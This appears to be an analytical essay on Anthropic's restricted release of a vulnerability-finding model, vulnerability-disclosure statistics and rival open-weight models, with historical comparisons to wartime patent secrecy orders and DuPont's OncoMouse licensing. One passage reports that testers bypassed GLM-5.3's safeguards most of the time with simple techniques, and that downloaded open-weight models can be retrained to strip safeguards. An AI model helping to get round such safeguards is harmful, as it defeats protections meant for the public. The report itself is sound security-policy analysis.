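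In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The new partners included power, water and telephone companies and healthcare providers, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* quotes the company's estimate that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

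Anthropic itself picked the programme's original partners. By October, security professionals could apply for one of three levels of access, and Anthropic moved those partners into one of the levels.

### Thousands of flaws found, few fixed

At launch, maintainers had yet to fix more than 99% of the flaws Mythos had found, according to daily.dev. Anthropic therefore kept the details private and published cryptographic hashes for many of them. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. It does not reveal the contents, but anyone who later sees the document can use it to check that the document has not changed.

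Most of what outsiders know about the results since then comes from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has followed the ledger since it opened. On 2 November Anthropic reported 37,966 possible flaws, of which 7,349 had entries in the ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives Garrity's breakdown of those entries.

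| Status in the ledger | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

Garrity harshly criticizes these numbers in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Between 8 September and 2 November, Anthropic added 11,813 possible flaws to its total and marked only 15 more as fixed. Over the same weeks, the number of duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600. Garrity had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the flaw and fix it first.

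The count of 217 understates how many flaws maintainers have fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) compared it with Anthropic's dashboard, which counts 629 flaws with a published fix, whether or not the maintainer answered the report. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects by then, so maintainers had fixed about 12%. That is within the 5 to 26% that Lbath and colleagues found for bulk reports to outside maintainers. Neither count includes what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products, which may be where Glasswing helped most. Mosk found that early access more than doubled the flaws American firms disclosed, which suggests that Glasswing did help such companies.

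The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Anthropic says that 94.2% of the findings it has had checked were real. But outside security firms had checked only 6,376 findings, about 17% of the total, and the 94.2% counts duplicates as real. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had assessed 34 by early November. He found that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and left nine undecided. Curl is unusually well tested, so its remaining flaws may be harder to tell from false alarms. Still, a maintainer who has to reject 19 reports to confirm six minor flaws has a good reason to put off reading new ones.

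### Why a head start depends on repairs

Mythos speeds up only the search for flaws. Before a flaw is harmless, someone still has to confirm it, a maintainer has to write and test a fix, and users have to install it. Anthropic said in October, in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand.

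A simple model gives an idea of how much this delay costs. Let T be the length of the head start in days, d the delay before a maintainer gets the report, and m the median time from report to fix. If flaws are fixed at a constant rate, the share still open when the head start ends is

2^(−(T − d)/m).

Suppose T is 140 days, roughly the time before a comparable open-weight model appeared, and m is 108 days, the middle of the range Lbath and colleagues found for vendors in one disclosure programme. Then 41% of the flaws would still be unfixed after 140 days if every report went out on the first day, and 73% if every report went out 90 days late. Real users are worse off, because many install fixes late or never.

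Anthropic first responded by letting maintainers do more of the checking. Its OSS Scanner, launched in October, scans open-source projects for free and sends the findings straight to maintainers who sign up. Anthropic has sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for every finding. Sending reports unchecked removes the delay, d, but may lengthen m, since volunteers now have to sort the real flaws from the false ones.

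The obvious next step is to have AI write the fixes, but this does not yet work reliably. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested two strong models on fixing six serious flaws under a range of conditions. The models often closed only some of the routes an attacker could use, or changed how the program behaved. Six flaws is a small sample, and the researchers chose complicated ones. But a bad fix can be worse than none if people believe the problem is gone.

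In November Anthropic also shortened its disclosure deadlines. From January 2027 it will wait 30 days instead of 90 before disclosing a serious flaw, and 45 days for others. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that a flaw one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so a flaw can no longer be expected to stay secret for months. The company says it is seeing more of these rediscoveries but gives no figures.

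The reasoning is sound, but the new deadline is much shorter than most repairs have taken. With m at 108 days, maintainers would fix about 44% of flaws within 90 days and only 18% within 30. The shorter deadline should speed them up, and Anthropic will agree to a longer one where a fix is unavoidably slow. It has also been lenient so far, keeping some serious flaws undisclosed past the old 90-day deadline. If it enforces the new deadline strictly and maintainers do not speed up, it will disclose many flaws that attackers can still exploit.

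### How long the lead lasted

On the day Anthropic announced Mythos, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model, which it also planned to offer only to a small set of companies. A second cautious lab with the same ability does not end defenders' head start over attackers, but it shows that the ability depended little on anything only Anthropic knew.

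Open-weight models are a bigger problem for this strategy because nobody can control who uses them. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to be widely available in six to twelve months, but it took about three. On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks because it considered the model's hacking ability dangerous, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. Z.ai tested the model with selected security partners during the delay, then released it under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it.

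Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic in September that models with abilities like those of Mythos "have now arrived". The comparison behind this is from Blanco (2026), *GLM-5.3*, in which GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. On this measure, the restriction gave defenders a lead of less than five months.

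Other tests put GLM-5.3 further back. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model, but still behind the leading models. Leads are generally getting shorter. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at six to ten months for most of 2025, before it narrowed to four to seven months.

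By then, Anthropic was also selling a stronger model to the public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes one model released in two forms on 1 September. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as hacking and biology. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with fewer restrictions. Provided the safeguards worked, the company no longer had to choose between releasing a model and withholding it.

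GLM-5.3 has much weaker safeguards. Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques, none of which worked on the safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing a competitor's product, but the exact percentages matter little because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards.

The predicted wave of attacks had not visibly arrived by early October. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who noted that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does so only slightly, because a month is a short time to plan a major attack and victims usually cannot tell which model an attacker used.

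### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can learn from a model without having its weights. In distillation, developers send a strong model many questions and train their own model on the answers. This makes the new model more likely to give the same answers, just as ordinary training does with human-written text. Answers with worked steps are especially useful because they also show how to solve the problem. A record of a successful hack could teach a weaker model to carry out similar ones.

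Companies often use this method to make cheaper versions of their own models. It is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing it on a large scale. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai did not respond to Axios, and it is hard to prove distillation from how similar two models are.

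On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington considers distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

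In the head-start model, distillation adds to the leak rate, l. Restricting access should lower l, because a lab can watch 200 known customers far more closely than millions of anonymous ones. But this protects only the restricted model. If better coding leads to better hacking, a rival could gain much of the hacking ability by distilling coding skill from the models a lab sells to everyone. Nobody has shown that Z.ai copied Mythos, and it could have progressed as quickly without doing so.

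### When the government decides

Glasswing was voluntary and Anthropic chose its terms, but in June the US government took away some of that choice. An executive order that month called for a voluntary arrangement under which officials could examine top models up to 30 days before release. Then, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls (rules on sharing technology with foreign countries and people) to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

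A government may know about threats that a lab does not, and it has less reason to let sales influence a decision. But the withdrawal showed that organisations relying on a hosted model can lose it at short notice. On 16 June, four days after the withdrawal began, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, so it was not a substitute for Anthropic's best model. Still, export controls that can take a model off an American company's servers cannot remove copies that people around the world have already downloaded.

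OpenAI also reserves the strongest hacking abilities of Astra, its leading model, for trusted testers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register for the models that are best at exploiting flaws, with Z.ai, which temporarily delayed release. A delay lets a lab find problems before release, but the lab needs continuing control to respond to those that appear afterwards.

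### The precedent of GPT-2

OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 because it worried that people would use the model to produce spam and fake news. The first version, released in February, had 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse and worked with other researchers on ways to detect the model's text.

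Others built their own versions without waiting for OpenAI to release the model. Connor Leahy, who later ran Conjecture, built one as a student and planned to publish it, but decided not to after talking to OpenAI and others. The two Brown students released theirs in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing. The restriction on the largest model therefore held for about six months, slightly longer than the one on Mythos.

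OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) reported no strong evidence of misuse and described a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. Many people concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. The record is consistent with that view, but also with a useful precaution against a risk that turned out to be small. OpenAI could not have known in February which was correct.

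In *Claude Mythos the System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls Mythos the first model since GPT-2 that a lab initially withheld from the public entirely. He says OpenAI withheld GPT-2 as a general precaution because it did not know what it had. Anthropic could point to thousands of specific software flaws. Defenders could also make more use of the delay, because companies could repair the flaws they learned about from Mythos, while in 2019 there was no similar fix for convincing fake news.

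### Large firms and marketing

Restricted access gives an advantage to the organizations that get it. Some of that advantage is hard to avoid, because a flaw in Windows affects far more people than a flaw in a small company's booking system, and small companies benefit when Microsoft fixes Windows. The stronger complaint is that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, both launch partners, sell security products, and smaller rivals had to compete with them for months without Mythos. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also resell access to the model through their cloud services.

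Open-source maintainers could apply for access and now get free scans, but unlike large companies, they often lack the staff to handle the reports they receive. In October, the curl project began to accept reports of minor and moderate flaws only in public, because so many were arriving from all sources. Money for people to check and fix flaws would probably help such projects more than free use of a model that finds them, yet Anthropic's initial donations were 4% of the amount it promised in credits.

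Garrity wondered whether Glasswing was mainly a marketing campaign. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all flaws published in 2026, and attackers had exploited only two of the 442. KIberblick notes that VulnCheck sells data on flaws and advertises its own products in the same post. The low number of attacks could mean that the flaws were unimportant, but also that defenders fixed them in time.

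Anthropic announced that Mythos was too dangerous to sell. Independent tests of the model found a real advance, and OpenAI and Z.ai both delayed or limited models for the same reason. The announcement was also good publicity for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares that year. The launch claims were weakest on how much safer software would become, because that depended on repairs Anthropic did not control.

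Both complaints would be weaker if someone other than the seller decided who got access. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might be the ideal home for such projects in the medium term. Anthropic could start by publishing how many organisations apply to its three tiers, how many it refuses and why.

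## American secrecy orders on patents in the Second World War

Anthropic chose who could use Mythos, although in June 2026 the US government briefly made the company withdraw its two most advanced models. During the Second World War, the government took this kind of choice away from thousands of private inventors by ordering them to keep about 11,200 inventions secret, including radar equipment and synthetic rubber. It lifted most of the remaining orders on a single day in 1945, which lets economists measure some of the harm the secrecy caused.

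### How the government made an invention secret

A patent lets an inventor stop others from making or selling an invention for some years, in return for describing it publicly. On 1 July 1940, Congress let the Patent Office issue secrecy orders on any invention whose disclosure might be "detrimental to the public safety or defense". An order forbade the inventor to disclose the invention and froze the application, so the inventor got no patent.

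*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses wartime records to describe how secrecy orders were issued. Examiners in the Patent Office's 65 divisions read each application and sent anything related to national defence to a special office. Staff from four agencies reviewed it there: the War Department, the War Production Board, the Petroleum Administration for War, and the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which ran much of the government's wartime research. If any one of them recommended secrecy, the Patent Office issued an order.

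The inventor then received a standard letter. It offered no appeal but suggested letting the government use the invention, for which the inventor might later be able to claim payment. Anyone who disclosed the invention could lose the patent and, from 1941, face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

One agency could impose an order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which took two to six months. The most cautious agency therefore decided whether an order stayed in force, as the most cautious party does under Conjecture's rules for releasing its secrets. In practice reviewers often deferred to the armed services, which probably reduced the bias towards secrecy. But one official wrote in 1945 that the natural tendency was to "play it safe" and leave orders in force.

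The Patent Office issued secrecy orders for about one application in 25 overall, but the share was far higher in some fields. Among applications from 1939 to 1945 that eventually became patents, it was 45% in cryptography, 38% in radar and 29% in synthetic resins and rubber.

A secrecy order could also endanger a company's patent rights abroad. National Cash Register risked losing its rights in Britain unless it pursued an application there, which its American secrecy order prohibited.

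On 30 November 1945 the Patent Office lifted all remaining orders except those an agency had asked to keep. Fewer than 800 were left by the end of the year, most of them on nuclear energy. Two applications on cryptography stayed secret until 2000.

### Which firms stopped patenting

Gross found 8,475 of the secret applications in government archives, about three-quarters of the total. Of these, 6,353 had become patents by 1979. He also found about 19,000 applications that the agencies had reviewed and cleared. These are a better comparison group for the secret applications than ordinary patents, because an examiner had thought them sensitive too. He left out the atomic bomb project, whose secrecy orders mostly stayed in force after the war.

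To measure the effect on firms, Gross studied those that had patented in a broad technical field before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order in that field during the war. He checked whether firms with a larger share of their applications under secrecy orders were less likely to patent in the field afterwards, compared with the early 1930s. The table gives the estimated change, in percentage points, in a firm's chance of patenting in the field if that share rose from zero to 100%. An asterisk marks estimates that could easily be due to chance.

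| Firms | 1946–50 | 1951–55 | 1956–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| With government research contracts | +12* | +9* | +3* |
| Without government research contracts | −40 | −38 | −26 |
| Small (fewer than 20 patents before 1940) | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| Large | −22* | −18* | −18* |

By these estimates, a firm with half its applications under secrecy orders was 13 or 14 percentage points less likely to patent in the field in the late 1940s. The effect lasted until at least 1960, long after most of the orders had ended. Gross suggests that once a firm had moved its researchers and equipment to other work, moving them back was expensive. Some firms stopped patenting altogether for a time.

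Firms with research contracts may have stayed in their fields because the government was their customer. Large firms had other fields to turn to. Gross adds that secrecy may even help an established firm by keeping rivals from learning about new inventions and competing with its existing products.

Part of the later drop in patenting among small firms may have started before the war. In the late 1930s, before there were any secrecy orders, the small firms that would later receive the most orders were already 27 points less likely to patent in their fields than in the early 1930s, though that estimate could be due to chance. Firms as a whole showed no such decline.

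Patent records also cannot show whether a firm stopped inventing or just stopped telling the Patent Office about its inventions.

### Delayed products and missing follow-on inventions

Du Pont, the largest American chemical manufacturer, received more secrecy orders than any other. Gross searched five of its product catalogues, from 1938 to 1955–56, for 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a typical catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues. By 1949 there was no clear difference between the two groups. The orders therefore seem to have delayed products by a few years without keeping them off the market permanently. However, this evidence covers only one company, and its customers may have bought similar products elsewhere.

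Secrecy can also stop other inventors from building on an idea. Patents cite the earlier patents they relate to, so Gross used citations to look for this effect. A direct comparison of secret patents with others would have been misleading, because the agencies had picked out important inventions. Secret patents received about 2.5 more citations than ordinary ones from the same field and year, compared with an average of 4.6.

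Instead, he compared long secrecy with short secrecy. An order delayed a patent filed in 1940 by about two and a half years on average, but had little effect on one filed in 1945. For each year, Gross estimated the gap between secret patents and those the agencies had reviewed and cleared, in the chance that at least one later patent cited them. Among firms without government research contracts, the gap changed by

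(secret − cleared, 1945) − (secret − cleared, 1940) = 6.4 − (−6.5) = 12.9 percentage points.

On average, 86% of these firms' patents received at least one citation, so a loss of 13 points is substantial.

Several checks support the result. Secrecy did not reduce citations by the firm that owned the patent, which already knew the secret. Gross also got similar results when he counted how often later patents reused new words from the titles of secret ones. Hidden differences between the patents could account for the 1945 estimate only if they mattered about three times as much as the differences he could measure.

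But the effect disappears when Gross includes firms with government contracts. He points out that contractors could sometimes get permission to show a secret invention to trusted people, such as military suppliers, so others may have known about their inventions all along. This explanation is plausible, but contractors differed from other firms in many other ways. The citation record starts in February 1947, so it misses any earlier inventions that built on these patents.

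Gross found the clearest loss in whether a patent received one or two citations, and could not detect a loss at higher numbers. Secrecy may therefore have prevented the few later inventions that would have built on modest ones, while major inventions attracted plenty of attention once they were public. Most of the missing citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the original invention. Later inventors cited long-secret patents about as often as others, so secrecy seems to have delayed progress without causing people to forget the ideas.

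The total loss to the economy is unknown. Patenting in the fields with the most orders grew quickly both before and after the war, which suggests that the loss was limited, but there are no similar fields without orders to compare them with.

### Whether the secrets stayed secret

Gross also tested whether the programme kept inventions secret. He traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed between 1940 and 1945 through the full text of other patents and Google's collection of scanned books. If secret ideas had leaked into print, their vocabulary should have spread during the war.

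Until 1945, the use of words from secret patents changed no faster than the use of other new words. It then jumped and stayed higher. In the books, there was no such jump for words from applications that the agencies had reviewed and cleared.

This is good evidence that the inventions stayed out of print, but the patent orders were only part of the reason, because the government was also classifying its own research. Some of the jump may reflect new products becoming famous. In a summary of the study, Gross gives "radar", "fission" and "penicillin" as examples of words from secret patents, but Alexander Fleming had published his discovery of penicillin in 1929.

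Books also reveal little about what spies knew. The Soviet Union obtained detailed information about the atomic bomb during the war, while the American public knew nothing of it. The fact that secrets stayed out of wartime publications is therefore little reassurance to a lab worried about theft by a foreign government.

### Evidence from peacetime

De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024), in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, studied secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000. Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so they looked at older public patents that the secret inventions had built on. They matched 505 of these with 1,244 similar patents that public inventions had built on. Both groups had received the same number of citations before the orders began.

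While the orders were in force, the older patents that secret inventions built on received about 1.35 fewer citations than the others, a drop of 41% from the average of 3.3. Including the five years after publication increases the drop to 45%. A statistical method better suited to small counts gives smaller drops of 29% and 33%. Orders that lasted less than a year had no clear effect, which is expected because the Patent Office normally took about two years to grant a patent and published nothing before then.

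Some inventions do seem to be missing, but part of the drop may have another explanation. A published patent points readers to the older patents it cites, so hiding it could reduce their citations without reducing the number of new inventions. But de Rassenfosse and colleagues also counted new patents whose text closely resembled the older ones, whatever they cited, and found about a quarter fewer while the orders were in force.

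As in Gross's study, firms with military contracts seem to have been less affected. Citations from defence contractors fell by about 27% while the orders were in force, compared with 72% for everyone else. The two studies are not directly comparable, because Gross grouped firms by who owned the secret patent, while de Rassenfosse and colleagues grouped them by who cited it. But both results fit the idea that people inside the defence industry can learn about secret work in other ways.

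There is similar evidence from a later change that reduced secrecy. Since late 2000, the Patent Office has published most applications 18 months after filing instead of waiting until it grants a patent. Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed earlier publication, arguing that it would stifle invention. An analysis for CEPR, a network of economists, found that patenting and research spending rose instead. Those inventors could still get patents, however, whereas an AI lab that publishes a training method without patenting it leaves rivals free to use it.

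Many companies rely on trade-secret law instead of patents. Trade-secret law lets them sue someone who steals or leaks a confidential method, but not someone who works it out independently. Gross interprets his results using a 2017 study of American trade-secret law by Ivan Png, which suggests that large firms are more likely than small ones to switch between patents and secrecy. The firms that stopped patenting after the war were mainly small, so Gross thinks they probably cut back on research instead of hiding it. This inference is reasonable but indirect, since a firm that chooses secrecy may behave differently from one that is forced into it.

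### What carries over to an AI lab

A lab that keeps a secret by choice avoids some of the burdens of a wartime secrecy order. A firm under an order often could not sell its invention and had to wait for a patent. An AI company can use a secret training method immediately and sell the model it produces, so it has no reason to leave the field. The secrecy mostly hurts other researchers, who cannot build on the method. A company that considers only its own interests is therefore likely to keep too much secret, even when it believes it is preventing harm.

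It is hard to say how much harm secrecy would do in AI. Rivals seem to catch up with leading models within four to eight months, while secrecy orders delayed patents from 1940 by two and a half years. But AI researchers build on each other's work much faster than wartime chemists did, so each month of secrecy may do more harm.

The success of wartime secrecy is an even weaker guide to whether a lab can keep a method secret. The government could threaten inventors with prison, and if a second American applied for a patent on the same idea, it could issue another order. A lab cannot stop a rival from rediscovering its method and publishing it.

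The results for government contractors may be the most useful to a lab. If others kept building on contractors' inventions because the contractors could show them to trusted people, a lab could reduce how much secrecy hinders later work by sharing a dangerous method with a few outside safety researchers. Nobody knows how often contractors got permission to share, though, so the idea is worth trying but unproven.

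### Secrecy orders today

Congress made the system permanent with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. An order now lasts one year unless the agency that requested it asks for a renewal. According to the law's text on govinfo, the government's publications site, the applicant can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Federal Register (2025) explains that the Patent Office must issue an order whenever the head of even one interested agency decides that disclosure would harm national security.

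The government uses this power much less than it did during the war. Gross counts 1,171 orders among 5.8 million applications from 2005 to 2015, or about one in 5,000. But the orders accumulate, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures, lists 6,471 in force at the end of September 2024. The 356 new orders that year were almost three times as many as the year before. The patent attorney Hansen (2026), in the video *Your patent sucks*, put the number in force at 6,543 in February.

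Over the five financial years to 2024, the government issued 674 secrecy orders and lifted 81. At that pace, lifting the orders already in force would take about 400 years. Either most of these inventions stay dangerous for a very long time, or the yearly renewal is largely a formality.

Even after a secrecy order ends, the inventor may gain little from the invention. The Federation of American Scientists reports that agencies lifted 77 orders in 2018, and the Patent Office had no record of later granting a patent on any of those inventions. De Rassenfosse and colleagues studied only secret inventions that were later patented, so they may have missed the inventions that secrecy harmed most.

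Most orders concern inventions that the government helped to pay for or has some claim to. None of the 356 new orders in 2024 applied to a purely private inventor, though Hansen counts 18 that did the following year. Orders on private inventors are the most open to legal challenge, because they forbid a private person to speak. The Federation of American Scientists (2013) thought they might violate the First Amendment, but found no sign that anyone had tested this in court. An inventor can ask for compensation, but Hansen points out that it is hard to prove the value of an invention that nobody was allowed to sell.

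In 2012, the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to inventions that matter to the country's "economic security", an idea the House of Representatives had raised. Companies and lawyers objected that this would deprive inventors of technical information and push research out of the patent system. Congress has not adopted the idea, which would have made secrecy orders much more relevant to AI, where the government wants to protect a commercial lead as well as military secrets.

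### A training method that nobody patents

A secrecy order applies to a patent application. If a lab discovers a dangerous training method and never applies for a patent, the Patent Office has no application to restrict under the Invention Secrecy Act, whether the lab keeps the method secret or posts it online. The law could cover a lab that does seek patents, as Google did for the transformer. But if the government started issuing many orders on AI methods, labs could avoid them by no longer applying for patents.

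Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, certain information about the design, production and use of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government used the law to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court decided whether the law was constitutional.

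This law does not cover a general method for training AI, though it might cover something a model produces, such as a working bomb design. Congress could pass a similar law for dangerous AI methods, but defining what counts would be much harder. Few people outside governments need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, while the same training method might improve both a hacking tool and a medical chatbot.

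Export controls can apply to knowledge as well as goods, but they exempt much research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that research intended for publication counts as "fundamental research" and needs no licence, even if no journal accepts it. Published information is also exempt, except for encryption code. A lab that publishes a dangerous training method is therefore generally outside these controls, but it may be subject to them if it withholds the method and explains it to a colleague abroad. Whether it then needs a licence depends on the technology and the country.

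Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, tells its staff that they lose the exemption if they let a sponsor or the government approve their publications, or if they accept limits on their team members' nationalities. The NSA reportedly wants a first look at code-breaking results. If that became a right to approve papers, labs might need export licences before foreign employees could see some of the work.

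None of these laws lets the government routinely stop an American lab from publishing a general training method that it developed with its own money and never tried to patent. Congress could extend secrecy orders to such methods, but the Patent Office finds sensitive inventions because inventors apply for patents. The government would first have to require labs to report their unpatented AI findings.

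## Genetically engineered mice and the licensing of university research

American universities, unlike AI labs, already have to report inventions made with federal research money. In return, they may patent those inventions and license them to companies. Universities also license discoveries that companies helped fund. In 1988 Harvard gave the chemical company DuPont control over one of these, a mouse engineered to develop cancer. DuPont set strict terms for scientists who wanted to use the mouse, then relaxed them for academics in the late 1990s. Economists used the change to measure how much a licence can limit the use of a published discovery.

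### How universities came to own discoveries

Before 1980, the US government usually kept the rights to inventions it had paid for. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities own them, provided they shared the royalties with the inventors. The government kept a free licence for its own use and, under certain conditions, can "march in" and have the invention licensed to other firms. Also in 1980, the Supreme Court ruled that inventors could patent genetically engineered organisms.

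Under the Act, universities were now supposed to promote the commercial development of their discoveries as well as spread knowledge, according to NIH's *Report of the National Institutes of Health Working Group on Research Tools* (1998). (NIH is the US government's main funder of medical research.) Many set up a technology-transfer office to do this. Scientists tell the office about their discoveries, and it decides whether to patent them, looks for interested companies and negotiates the licences. As the National Academies point out, a researcher who wants a patent has a reason to delay publishing until the application is ready.

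University staff also check material transfer agreements, the contracts that set what a recipient may do with someone else's research materials, such as a cell line or a mouse. The University of Pennsylvania reviewed 425 of these in a year, up from 197 the year before. One scientist told the NIH group that the staff who handled them were "paper pushers who sit on these documents and try to find errors". The group found that some scientists used the agreements to delay or block a rival while appearing willing to share. It also noticed that every institution valued its own discoveries far more than the ones it borrowed.

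Lita Nelson, who ran MIT's licensing office, said agreements between universities were often painless (National Research Council, *Finding the Path*, 1999). Most used the same one-page form. The harder cases usually involved a company.

### DuPont's terms

Philip Leder and Timothy Stewart at Harvard made the mouse by inserting an oncogene, a gene that can cause cancer, into mouse embryos. Harvard applied for a patent in 1984, a few months before the two submitted their paper. Over the next four years other scientists repeated the work, made similar mice with other oncogenes and shared them, as biologists had long done. In 1988 the Patent Office granted the patent, the first on an animal. DuPont, which had helped fund Leder's lab in return for the first chance to license its discoveries, took an exclusive licence.

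Murray and Stern (2007), in *When Ideas Are Not Free*, describe what DuPont then asked of academics. They had to pay a high price for each mouse, which The Harvard Crimson's *Patent Pending* (2016) puts at about five times that of other laboratory mice. They could not freely breed the mice or give them to colleagues, and DuPont wanted to see papers before publication. It also claimed "reach-through" rights, a share of the income from anything a scientist later invented using the mouse. If a lab used the mouse to find a cancer drug, DuPont would be owed part of the drug's revenue. DuPont read the patent as covering any animal with any added oncogene, so scientists could not avoid these terms by engineering their own mice.

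DuPont also owned Cre-lox, a method its own researchers had developed for cutting and pasting DNA. Scientists can use it to switch off a gene in one organ, such as the liver, and leave the gene working everywhere else. DuPont controlled Cre-lox mice even more tightly, and no public repository distributed them before 1998.

The University of Utah, by contrast, never enforced its patent on "knock-out" mice, in which a chosen gene is disabled throughout the body. Scientists could buy these mice at roughly cost from the Jackson Laboratory, a nonprofit mouse repository in Maine.

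Many scientists ignored DuPont's licence terms. In 1992 the Jackson Laboratory's director announced that the laboratory would distribute cancer-prone mice without a licence. Colleagues shared Cre-lox mice privately, often in return for co-authorship. But universities worried about lawsuits, few signed DuPont's licence, and developing a new mouse took at least 18 months.

### The agreements of 1998 and 1999

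As head of NIH, Harold Varmus negotiated two agreements with DuPont. Under NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1998), NIH scientists and the institutions it funded could use Cre-lox free of charge for noncommercial research. The agreement excluded plant and agricultural uses and the making of libraries of altered mouse stem cells. A nonprofit that received a mouse from NIH could not pass it on without DuPont's consent. A company that wanted a mouse still needed a licence and had to pay, and NIH had to tell DuPont which companies had asked. The Jackson Laboratory made a separate deal that let it breed and distribute the mice.

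NIH's *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) did much the same for the cancer-prone mice, by then sold under the name OncoMouse. It prohibited academics from using the mice to test compounds for a company. Universities had to sign their own agreements with DuPont on these terms.

Russo reports in *Technology Transfer Pact Could Be A Model for Future Agreements* that a DuPont vice-president called the first deal a "role model". Academics no longer owed DuPont a share of later inventions or yearly progress reports, and DuPont kept the customers who could pay.

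Disputes continued where academic work came close to commercial use. CBS News' *Is Commerce Blocking Science?* describes a University of Pennsylvania scientist who wanted to test a company's approved cancer drug on his mice. The company declined because it wanted to avoid a patent dispute with DuPont. The University of California refused to sign a system-wide licence, but its Davis campus agreed to one after a researcher there bred mice without permission and received a warning letter. DuPont said it had 170 licences with nonprofits and 24 with companies, and could not see why people thought it was obstructing research.

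### What academics did with easier access

In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) compared mice covered by the agreements with mice that were not. Scientists who create a new mouse publish an article about it, and those who later use the mouse normally cite that article, so citations are a rough record of use. The sample has 2,171 such articles from 1987 to 1998, of which 28 describe Cre-lox mice and 102 describe OncoMice. The comparison group is 1,895 articles on knock-out mice and 146 on mice with natural mutations. The terms for using these two kinds of mice did not change.

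The model is a difference-in-differences on a logarithmic scale. For article j in year t,

log(expected citations) = a_j + b_t + c_age + ψD.

The term a_j accounts for differences in popularity between articles, b_t for yearly changes in citation habits, and c_age for the way interest in an article rises and fades. D is 1 for a Cre-lox or OncoMouse article once its agreement has had time to affect publications, and 0 otherwise. Murray and colleagues treated the year of each agreement and the year after it separately, because experiments take time to reach print. They estimated ψ at 0.264, which means the agreements raised citations by about 30% (e^0.264 ≈ 1.30), with a 95% confidence range of roughly 15% to 47%.

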